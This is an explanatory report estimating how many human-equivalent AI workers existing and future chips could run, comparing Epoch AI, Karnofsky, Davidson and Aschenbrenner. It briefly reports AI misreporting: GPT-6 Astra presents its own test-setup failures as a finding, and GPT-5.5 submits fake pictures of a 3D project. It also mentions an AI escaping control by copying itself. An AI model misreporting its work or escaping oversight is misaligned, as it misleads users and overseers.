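This is about 700 times the figure from brain computation, for the same chips on the same day. Working hours account for a factor of three, because the token measure assumes a person works eight hours a day, while the brain measure counts all 24. The rest comes from the difference in estimated computation per second. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 8 tokens per second. Based on Epoch AI's guess at its size, GPT-5 would need between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP per second to keep up, which is hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for the brain. Perhaps the model needs less computation than a brain to do the same thinking, or perhaps its tokens contain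 less thought. Comparing the two figures can't settle which, because neither measures whether the work got done.

The amount of human work a token represents also varies by task. Epoch AI gives translation as a case where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator takes two hours over a 600-word letter. Two hours of human thought is about 60,000 tokens, but the finished translation might be only 800. If a model wrote the translation straight out, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal almost six billion translators, many more than the world could employ. On hard problems, a model can instead need more tokens than a person, writing pages of reasoning to reach something an expert sees at once.

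### Tokens per finished task

The third measure counts the tokens a model uses to do a person's work, which avoids guessing how many tokens a human thought is equivalent to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long skilled people need. Debugging a certain program, for example, might take a programmer an hour. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task of that length. Eight such tasks fill a working day, so a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. On these tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for each "token" of human thought.

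Epoch AI then combined the estimates based on thinking speed and METR's tasks, leaving out the one based on brain computation. The result was a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

| Unit | One person's day | OpenAI's human-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain computation, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |
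| Brain computation, 8 hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 350,000 |
| METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Nonstop typing | 32,000 tokens | about 600 million |

Of the units in the table, finished tasks come closest to what people mean by work. But the exchange rate between tokens and tasks holds only for one model and one kind of task. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, got the top score on a widely used index of AI ability but wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model on the index's nine tests. An owner who switched from the median model to one like this and kept token output constant would finish perhaps a quarter as many tasks, though some would be tasks that other models fail. A forecast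 that holds tokens per task fixed while models improve can therefore be too high or too low.

### Working hours

Chips can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so an instance that works continuously at human speed does the work of 4.2 people. Multiplying the 7 million by 4.2 would double-count the hours outside the workday, because Epoch AI's token figures already compare 24 hours of machine output with an eight-hour human day, which accounts for a factor of three. The figures still need adjusting for weekends. Chips run seven days a week and employees work five, which raises the 7 million to 9.8 million.

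When the estimate is based on brain computation, correcting for working hours raises the count instead, because that calculation assumes the human brain also runs around the clock. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 116,000 brains running continuously are equivalent to about 490,000 workers.

The full factor of 4.2 also assumes that there is work to do at all hours. An agent that has to wait until nine in the morning for a manager to approve its next step gets no more done overnight than an employee would.

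### Speed

By any of these measures, an instance that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten human-equivalents, because it does as much work in a day as ten people. The count stays the same if an owner runs more instances at a proportionally lower speed. The GB200 rack described earlier writes 667,000 tokens per second at full load. At the speed of human thought, that is the output of about 79,000 people, however many sessions share the rack.

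When planning a project, though, it matters whether you have ten workers or one worker who is ten times as fast. If a proof takes a mathematician ten years because each step builds on the last, an instance running at ten times human speed might finish it in one year, while ten mathematicians at ordinary speed might still need close to ten. Speed helps less when the work has to wait for something else. If a programmer spends four hours of a ten-hour job thinking and six waiting for tests to run, thinking ten times as fast cuts the four hours to 24 minutes, but the job still takes 6.4 hours.

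Speed also costs extra. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price per token. A firm with a fixed budget could then buy only half as many tokens, but would get them sooner. This would halve its AI workforce in human-equivalents, though it might still be the right choice for an urgent job. Human-equivalents measure the volume of work, so anyone who cares about deadlines has to consider speed separately.

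### Quality, and who checks it

All this assumes the work is good enough to use. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, and a quick test can pick out the successes, each success takes twice as many tokens and the number of human-equivalents falls by half. Programmers often have such tests, but in many other jobs a person has to check the result.

The need for human checking can limit how much the AI contributes. If a task takes a person four hours to do and one hour to check, and the AI's work passes half the time, each accepted piece takes two hours of checking on average. A person who only checks then gets twice as much done as one who works alone, no matter how many more instances of the AI are added.

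Having another AI check the work has not gone well so far. The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. Its developers also tried AI judges, which overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 2.5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of the finished object. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting the geometry, which takes some of the same skills as doing the project.

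Failures also change the price comparison, because rejected work still costs money. For debugging that GPT-5 can do, Epoch AI estimates that an hour's worth of work costs $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for a human engineer. The 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth a total of $144,000, or $600 each on average. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Anthropic's model, could spend up to $150 per project in the test, and clients would have accepted about one result in six. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each accepted project would have cost around $950, excluding the cost of checking, which is more than the freelancer's price. This is an upper limit, since many attempts may have cost less.

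### Tasks that more copies don't help with

Some work is beyond a given model no matter how many tokens it uses, so Epoch AI restricted its estimate to tasks AI can do. This restriction matters more than any of the other adjustments. If no single instance of a model can do a job, a million together usually can't either, because they all run on the same weights.

The Remote Labor Index is one measure of how much work falls on each side of this line. Its projects came from 358 verified freelancers and include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's own, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

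When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by the following summer. Part of the gain came from the setup around the model, in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent faulty work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. The best rate had risen more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, but the best agent still could not complete most of the projects.

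Multiplying the two kinds of figure, for example by taking 41.3 percent of 7 million, would be a mistake, because the 7 million is an amount of work and the 41.3 percent is a share of the kinds of work. A company with a thousand data projects, all of which Fable 5.2 can do, would get the full benefit of every human-equivalent, while an animation studio whose projects all fall among the other 58.7 percent might get no benefit beyond some help with drafts.

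The results also raise doubts about using hours of human work as the unit. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of trades. A tokens-per-human-hour rate derived from software work may therefore be very inaccurate for a sound engineer or an architect.

Epoch AI has run a similar test using tasks from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, research planning and tracking data centres. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

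*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that an employee who met 65 percent of the requirements would have to redo the work, so a 65 percent score doesn't make a model 0.65 of a researcher. The unmet requirements were often the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so anyone who relied on its report would have been worse off than with no report.

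Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models in the November round met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This was a small test at one research organisation, whose standard is perhaps stricter than a typical client's. But the range of work AI can do is growing there too. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

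Both tests cover only work that someone can do at a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks of that kind, with gaps in unexpected places. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks. A model could therefore pass every test described here and still be unable to do most of a nurse's or a site manager's work.

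### Reading a figure of seven million

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million measures a rate of work. On tasks GPT-5 could do, OpenAI's inference chips could do about as much in a day as 7 million people do in eight hours. The figure is not a count of the sessions OpenAI was running, or of jobs, since few jobs consist entirely of tasks GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate by Li and Bye does count sessions, so its upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents is not directly comparable with the 7 million. Stewart (2026) says in *The Epoch Brief* that this upper bound assumes cheap models.

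Whether 7 million human-equivalents is a lot depends on the work they do. It is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees. But the whole human workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, so Epoch AI judged that this many digital workers would be too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do everything a person can. The leading AI companies had perhaps 10,000 employees between them, not all of them researchers. If AI could do AI research, 7 million human-equivalents would outnumber the people doing it by at least 700 to one, although so many might not be able to work usefully on the same problems.

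Two forecasters may agree on the chips, the model and the number of tokens, yet one may predict 100,000 AI workers and the other 80 million because they use different divisors to convert tokens into workers. Readers need to know both divisors before comparing the figures.

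## How many copies the computers that trained a model could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever builds the first human-level AI will have enough chips to run a large number of copies as soon as training ends. An AI population could therefore be large from the start.

Tom Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), made this argument with three quantities: the compute needed to train the model, the compute needed for one forward pass (a single run through the model's layers, which yields one token) and the length of the training run. In his made-up example, the training chips could perform 40 million forward passes a second, at a time when only hundreds of people at AI labs were working on the most advanced models. As a formula:

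*instances = training compute ÷ (length of training run × compute per second per instance)*

Dividing the training compute by the length of the run gives the chips' average speed, and dividing that speed by the compute one instance uses per second gives the number of instances the chips can run at once. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train over 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. The chips worked at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so if an instance uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, they can run 100,000 instances at once.

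Forecasters who agree on the formula have estimated anywhere from thousands to trillions of copies, because nobody knows how much computing power it will take to train or run a human-level AI.

### Karnofsky's 300 million years of work

The estimate of several hundred million copies on Cold Takes is for an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do whatever a person working remotely can do at a computer. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the cost of such an AI partly from the computing power of the brain. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train it and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it:

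*10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds*

That is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. If each copy runs for a year, several hundred million could run, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the working-age population.

He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which makes the population ten times as large. He also assumes that training takes less compute than in her central estimate, which makes the population smaller. He says that her central figures for both would have given even more copies, though at a later date. He warns that he has simplified. Cotra wanted to put bounds on the compute required, and did not predict that one enormous training run would suddenly produce a finished human-level AI.

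The 317 million years are an amount of work, like the person-hours in a builder's estimate. The number of copies that can run at the same time depends on how fast the chips are, and therefore on how long they took to train the model. For a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP:

| Length of training run | Speed of the chips (FLOP per second) | Copies at once | Time they need for 317 million years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
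| 100 days | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 billion | 100 days |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10²² | 317 million | 1 year |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10²² | 106 million | 3 years |

Training the same model faster takes more chips, which can then run more copies at once. Karnofsky's estimate of "several hundred million copies for a year" is the number that could run at once if training took a year. According to Epoch AI's data from 2024, leading models commonly trained for about 100 days, and none for more than 180. With a 100-day training run, Karnofsky's inputs give over a billion simultaneous copies.

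How long the copies can run also depends on whether the developer owns the chips. A developer who rents them and can spend only as much on running the model as on training it gets 317 million copy-years and then has to stop. An owner can keep the copies running until the hardware wears out, paying mainly for electricity and upkeep.

### Why training costs so much more than running

For a language model, the ratio between the two costs follows from how training works. Take a dense model, one that uses all its N weights for every token, and train it on D tokens of text. Passing a token through the model takes about 2N FLOP. In training, the software must also work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much again, or 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N for each token, or 6ND in total, while running the finished model costs 2N per token:

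*tokens the training budget could buy = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D*

Model size cancels out of the ratio of training compute to running compute, because a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute both to train on the same text and to run. The ratio is large because models are trained on so much text. At the speed of human thought, about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, a person would need some 330,000 working years to get through 20 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the compute used for training could instead have run the model for three times as many tokens of work.

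If D is 20 trillion, the compute used for training could generate 60 trillion tokens. That equals the output of 250 million workdays, or about a million working years of 250 days each. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could produce the daily output of 2.5 million people.

The result is much smaller for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The same amount of computation could run the model on 900 billion tokens, or about 15,000 working years. The potential population is nearly seventy times as large for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, simply because its training text is that much larger.

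The chips would run fewer instances than the formula predicts, because waiting for memory slows them more in inference than in training. If they reached 40 percent of their maximum speed in training and only 10 percent in inference, the estimate would fall from 2.5 million instances to about 600,000.

### A population of GPT-4s

Davidson worked out the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred it from an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. He used Chinchilla scaling, a rule from DeepMind research that a given amount of compute produces the best results when a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. This gave about 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. At two FLOP per weight, producing each token then takes 10¹² FLOP.

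He assumed that training took 115 days, or about 10 million seconds, so the chips worked at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They could therefore produce 3 million tokens per second. He allowed 10 tokens per second for one person's thinking, speaking and writing, which he considered generous. Dividing 3 million by 10 gives 300,000 instances of GPT-4.

Outside estimates since then put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and suggest that it uses perhaps 176 billion of its weights for each token. Those numbers double the estimated population to about 600,000. Both estimates count sessions running at about the speed of human thought. GPT-4 could not do most of what a professional does in a day.

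### The gap between one million years and 300 million

Karnofsky's 317 million years come to about 1.4 billion working years, because his copies work around the clock. That is about 1,400 times the million working years of a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Without the adjustment for working hours, his figure appears to be only about 300 times as large.

This gap comes entirely from the amount of training. If Karnofsky's AI were a dense language model that wrote at the speed of human thought, a little over 8 tokens per second, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would be enough to run a model with 6 trillion weights. Using 10³⁰ FLOP to train it would require about 28,000 trillion tokens, or 1,400 times 20 trillion.

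Nobody has that much text. In "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner puts a public collection of web pages at about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. A developer could train the model on other material, such as its own attempts at tasks, but would have to generate an enormous amount of it. If the developer instead kept to 20 tokens per weight, training with 10³⁰ FLOP would produce a much larger model, with about 90 trillion weights. Running that model would take more compute, so the compute used for training would be enough for about 90 million working years, compared with Karnofsky's 1.4 billion.

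If human-level AI takes less compute to train, it will arrive sooner, but its first population will be smaller. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2026 would use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If a run of that size produced a human-level AI that still needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, the same amount of compute could run only about 317,000 copies for a year.

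### What happens to running costs as models improve

To project the population forward, a forecaster has to estimate how much more compute models will need to run as training compute grows. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again. Each generation would then take 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. This gave 3 million instances for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Given his estimate for GPT-4, however, this GPT-6 would need 1,000 trillion tokens of training data, more than thirty times as many as in the collection of web pages that Aschenbrenner cites.

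In a 2023 report on how fast AI might advance, Davidson also considered an AI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. He supposed that developers would use a tenth of the year's computing power for training and another tenth for running copies that do AI research. The tenth used for running copies would be enough to run 3 trillion of them for a year. Each copy needs a hundred times as much computing power as one of Karnofsky's, but the training run is a million times as large. The estimate of 3 trillion therefore depends on human-level AI needing an extremely large training run. A run of 10³⁶ FLOP is about 5 million times as large as the largest that Epoch AI projected to be possible in 2030.

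Aschenbrenner assumed instead that the cost per token would stay about the same as models improved. In 2024, developers could use GPT-4 for less than GPT-3 had cost at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. He also argued that, under Chinchilla scaling, the compute needed to run a model rises only with the square root of the compute used to train it, and that better algorithms might save enough to cancel that rise.

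His calculation starts from prices. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. He expected tens of millions of chips by 2027, counted in units of Nvidia's A100, an older chip that rented for about $1 an hour. At these prices, thirty million of them would produce a trillion tokens per hour. He put human thought at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, so a trillion tokens would match the hourly output of 167 million people working day and night. He rounded this to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving enough to run 100 million AI researchers.

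This estimate covers more hardware than the machines that trained the model. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to reach 10 million A100-equivalents, and many more chips to be used for inference. At the prices he assumed, a training cluster of that size could run about 55 million human-equivalents. He also assumed a slow pace of human thought. At the pace Epoch AI used, 380 words (about 500 tokens) per minute, his original estimate of 167 million would drop to 33 million.

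He also says the owner could trade numbers for speed by running a million researchers at 100 times human speed instead of a larger number at five times. He bases this on a rule that one instance can run 25 times as fast if it replaces 125. Dividing 100 million by 125 gives about a million, but the 100 million are human-equivalents. If each instance already runs at five times human speed, there are only 20 million instances to divide, and the result should be about 160,000 very fast researchers.

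The effect of the running cost is easiest to see by holding the training run fixed. The largest run in Epoch AI's 2024 projections for 2030 was about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Over 100 days, that takes chips working at 2.2 × 10²² FLOP per second. If a person's work takes 10 tokens per second, four assumptions about the running cost give these populations:

| Assumption about running cost | FLOP per second per instance | Instances |
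|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training cost, from GPT-3 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | about 10,000 |
| Equals Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁵ | 22 million |
| Follows Chinchilla scaling | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 28 million |
| Stays at Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 | 10¹³ | 2.2 billion |

The highest result is more than 200,000 times the lowest, even though the chips and the training run are the same in every row. The lowest can be dismissed because it implies a model 600,000 times the size of GPT-3 but trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which would be a very poor use of the money.

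The flat-cost assumption behind the 2.2 billion is also hard to meet. If the model stays the size of GPT-4 while its training budget grows more than 6,000-fold, the developer needs more than 6,000 times as much training material. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because training still takes about 6ND operations however well the model learns. Developers can get around it by training a large model and then using it to teach a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Recent price cuts show that developers can make a given level of ability much cheaper after they have reached it, but the cuts are weaker evidence that the first model at a new level will be cheap.

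The two middle rows agree closely by coincidence, since the brain estimate is unrelated to how developers size language models. A calculation from chip numbers gives a similar result. Epoch AI projected that a leading developer might have about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. By one estimate, an H100 running GPT-4 produces 256 tokens per second. With a model that has 100 times as many weights, it might produce 2.56 tokens per second, so all the chips together could run 26 million instances at 10 tokens per second each. If later chips spend less time waiting for memory, the total might reach 87 million.

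### When each task takes more tokens

These forecasts date from 2022 to 2024, when chatbots usually answered immediately. Late in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and other developers followed. Such models can solve harder problems, but they produce many more tokens for each task. This change affects every calculation that counts a person as a fixed number of tokens per second.

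Aschenbrenner expected models to think for longer and argued that his figure of 100 tokens per minute already allowed for this. That figure gives 6,000 tokens for an hour of human work, which was much too low. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-5 typically needed at least 100,000 tokens for the same amount of work. Elsewhere in the series, Aschenbrenner equated a person's working week with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

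With half the chips set aside, his forecast leaves 12 trillion tokens a day. At GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, that would equal the work of 1.5 to 15 million people on eight-hour days. His 100 million researchers work around the clock, so they equal about 300 million people on eight-hour days.

Aschenbrenner was too cautious about the supply of tokens, however. His forecast assumes that each chip produces about 9 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 with about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 460 tokens per second for each. An H100 does the work of about three A100s, so this is roughly fifteen times the output he assumed. By this estimate, OpenAI was already producing most of the 24 trillion tokens a day that he expected in 2027 from a far larger stock of chips.

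The same correction lowers the estimate for the model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training chips could match the work of 2.5 million people if each token did as much as a token of human thought. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, they would match between 75,000 and 750,000 people, without allowing for slower inference. This is still more people than any AI company employs, but far fewer than the populations Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner describe.

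Davidson raised this problem himself in his talk. The first AI able to do a researcher's job might need a thousand forward passes to match one second of human work. In his example, the 40 million passes per second would equal 40,000 people. He answered that even 40,000 would be a dramatic increase over the hundreds of people then doing the work. He added that the full number would apply at some later point, when an AI would need only a few passes to match an expert's second of thought.

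If the second answer is right, part of the original argument no longer holds. An AI that needs a thousand passes at first and only a few some years later would produce a population that grows over those years instead of appearing all at once. Davidson's 2023 report went further, arguing that a developer with enough compute for trillions of copies could reach human-level performance earlier by training a weaker model and letting it compute for much longer on each task than by waiting for an efficient one. The first AIs able to do everything a person can would then need so much compute to run that they might amount to a smaller workforce than the human one.

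The AI population could still grow fast from that point. Davidson notes that cutting the compute needed per copy tenfold would turn 30 million AI workers into 300 million on the same chips. The speed of this growth therefore depends on how soon developers find such reductions after the first success.

Reasoning models have also made it less clear when to start counting. In the argument, a single training run produces a human-level AI, and the population is counted from the day that run ends. If models keep reaching a professional standard in some kinds of work long before others, there may never be a day when the first human-level AI is finished, and each kind of work will have its own start date and initial population.

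### Will the copies stay on the training cluster?

Basing the estimate on the training run is useful because the developer must have controlled at least that many chips, but it may control many more. Epoch AI found that companies get good value from dividing their computing power about equally between training and inference. A developer that did this and then stopped training could run about twice as many copies as its training chips alone allow. Two or three developers might also reach human-level AI at about the same time, each with its own chips.

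The copies could spread to other companies' chips. Suppose only one company has an AI that can do any remote job, and a cloud provider rents out computing power to the highest bidder. The company can turn each hour of chip time into an hour of professional work, so it can outbid customers who use the chips for anything less valuable. It can then spend the income on renting more chips. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, but the provider's chips run human-level AI whichever company wins. Karnofsky calls his figure a starting point for this reason, and thinks earnings from the first copies could quickly pay for billions of copies.

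The weights could also leave the company without its consent. If someone stole them and put them on the internet, anyone with suitable chips could run the model. An AI that escaped its developer's control might copy itself to other machines. In both cases, the number of copies would be hard to estimate from the size of the original training cluster.

Several things could slow the spread of copies to other computers. Cloud providers have long contracts with existing customers, and rival developers are unlikely to give up chips they need themselves. Clients take time to decide which work to hand over, so the developer's income would be limited at first. A government that feared theft might also forbid the developer to run the model on computers outside its control. For months, or perhaps longer, the training cluster and the developer's other chips might run nearly all the copies.

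The initial population could have a lasting effect if the first copies make a decisive discovery or find ways to run the model far more cheaply. If they mostly earn money and pass tests while competitors catch up, its size will soon matter little, and the number of suitable chips in the world will then limit the AI population.

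## How many AI agents existing and planned chips could run

Once copies can run on other companies' computers, the cluster that trained the model no longer sets their number. A forecaster can start instead from all the AI chips that exist or will soon exist:

*agents = number of chips × agents each chip can serve*

This calculation uses models already on the market, so it doesn't require guessing how much compute a human-level AI will need. Jason Li of Epoch AI applied it to three years of chip production in an October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Li and Bye summarise.

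### From memory shipments to agents

Li began with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits chip production. HBM is also convenient to count because chips designed by several companies use it, including the TPUs that Broadcom makes with Google, which a count of Nvidia's sales would miss. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of these AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

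Li then converted the memory into GB300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia GB300 chips that manufacturers could build with it. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips.

The last step is to multiply by the number of agents one chip can serve at once. An agent here is again a single running session of the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Li compared five models and estimated that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, the most capable ones available, or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. Even the figure for a single model is uncertain by a factor of two because developers of such models don't publish their designs.

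Engineers can measure the number of agents per chip directly when a model's weights are public. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia reports that in this test each GB300 chip served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 1.4 for the older H200.

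If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of those chips would then run between one and five frontier agents. One continuously running Fable 5 agent may therefore use half a chip or more, while a DeepSeek agent uses less than a fiftieth of one.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold only about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Manufacturers therefore still had to make most of the hardware in Li's estimate.

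### How much text each agent works with

The number of agents per chip also depends on the length of their sessions. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second those 3.4 million chips could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6, after correcting for the inefficiencies of real machines. Dividing by the slowest acceptable pace, 35 tokens per second, converts the answers into sessions:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Tokens written per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second | Sessions per chip |
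|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The population varies by a factor of 40 even with the same chips and model. The middle row is close to Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip, although the models and methods differ. The bottom row is probably too low for agents, because that figure is based on chips reprocessing all 128,000 tokens for every reply, while real agents keep most of that text in the cache.

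Li's range for frontier models therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty. If agents take on longer projects and need more text in memory, each chip will serve fewer of them, unless developers compress the cache further.

### The agents beside the human workforce

Running day and night, 30 to 170 million agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Even the low estimate exceeds the hours worked by the United States' knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, who number about 100 million in a population of 342 million. The world's workforce is roughly 3.6 billion, so the frontier agents would add between 4 and 19 percent to the hours people work now.

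The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. That is more than twice the world's workforce and about the number of people alive.

An hour of an agent's time can be worth much less or much more than an hour of an employee's. Even Fable 5.2, a later version of the model that gives the lowest count here, fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. But an agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces nearly 1,600 words a minute, about four times the 380 that Epoch AI takes as the speed of human thought. If the agent is good at the job, it may finish a day's work in a morning, which a count of hours doesn't capture.

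The conversion to employees also assumes that each agent works nights and weekends. If customers want agents only during a 40-hour working week, 30 to 170 million agents supply only as many working hours as the same number of people.

### Chips that are not running agents

Li's totals assume that every chip made over the three years is in a data centre, has power and runs only agents.

Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The higher figure assumes three months between sale and first use, and the lower one assumes six. The delay has a large effect when production is growing fast, because the newest chips make up a large part of the total. If the same proportions hold at the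 end of 2027, the chips in operation could run 24 to 136 million frontier agents with a three-month delay, or 18 to 102 million with a six-month delay. The remaining chips would come into use in 2028 if their owners had buildings and electricity for them.

A larger correction comes from what owners do with the chips. When they estimate revenue, Li and Bye suppose that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers. Applied to the agents, this gives:

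*0.2 × 30 to 170 million = 6 to 34 million frontier agents*

These agents would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time employees, instead of 140 to 700 million. Most of the lower range is near or below the number of American knowledge workers. If the same fifth of the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run 380 million agents, which would work as many hours as 1.6 billion employees.

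Li and Bye call the 20 percent conservative. Data on who uses the world's chips suggest that it was about right for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December of that year. Dividing them by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation gives each developer's share:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent interval | Share of chips in operation |
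|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38–51% |

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference. If the other four companies did the same, inference for all five took 19 to 26 percent of the chips in operation. Much of that inference went to chatbot conversations and other brief requests, which left less for agents. But other companies also run agents, often on models whose weights anyone can download. Cloud providers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips not counted in the table.

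Many of the remaining chips do work unrelated to language models. At Meta, for example, a large share run the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Others generate images, control robots or model proteins. Their owners could switch them to agents if agents were more profitable, so the 20 percent could rise.

These shares describe who uses the chips, not who owns them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A developer can therefore expand its AI population quickly by renting more chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI).

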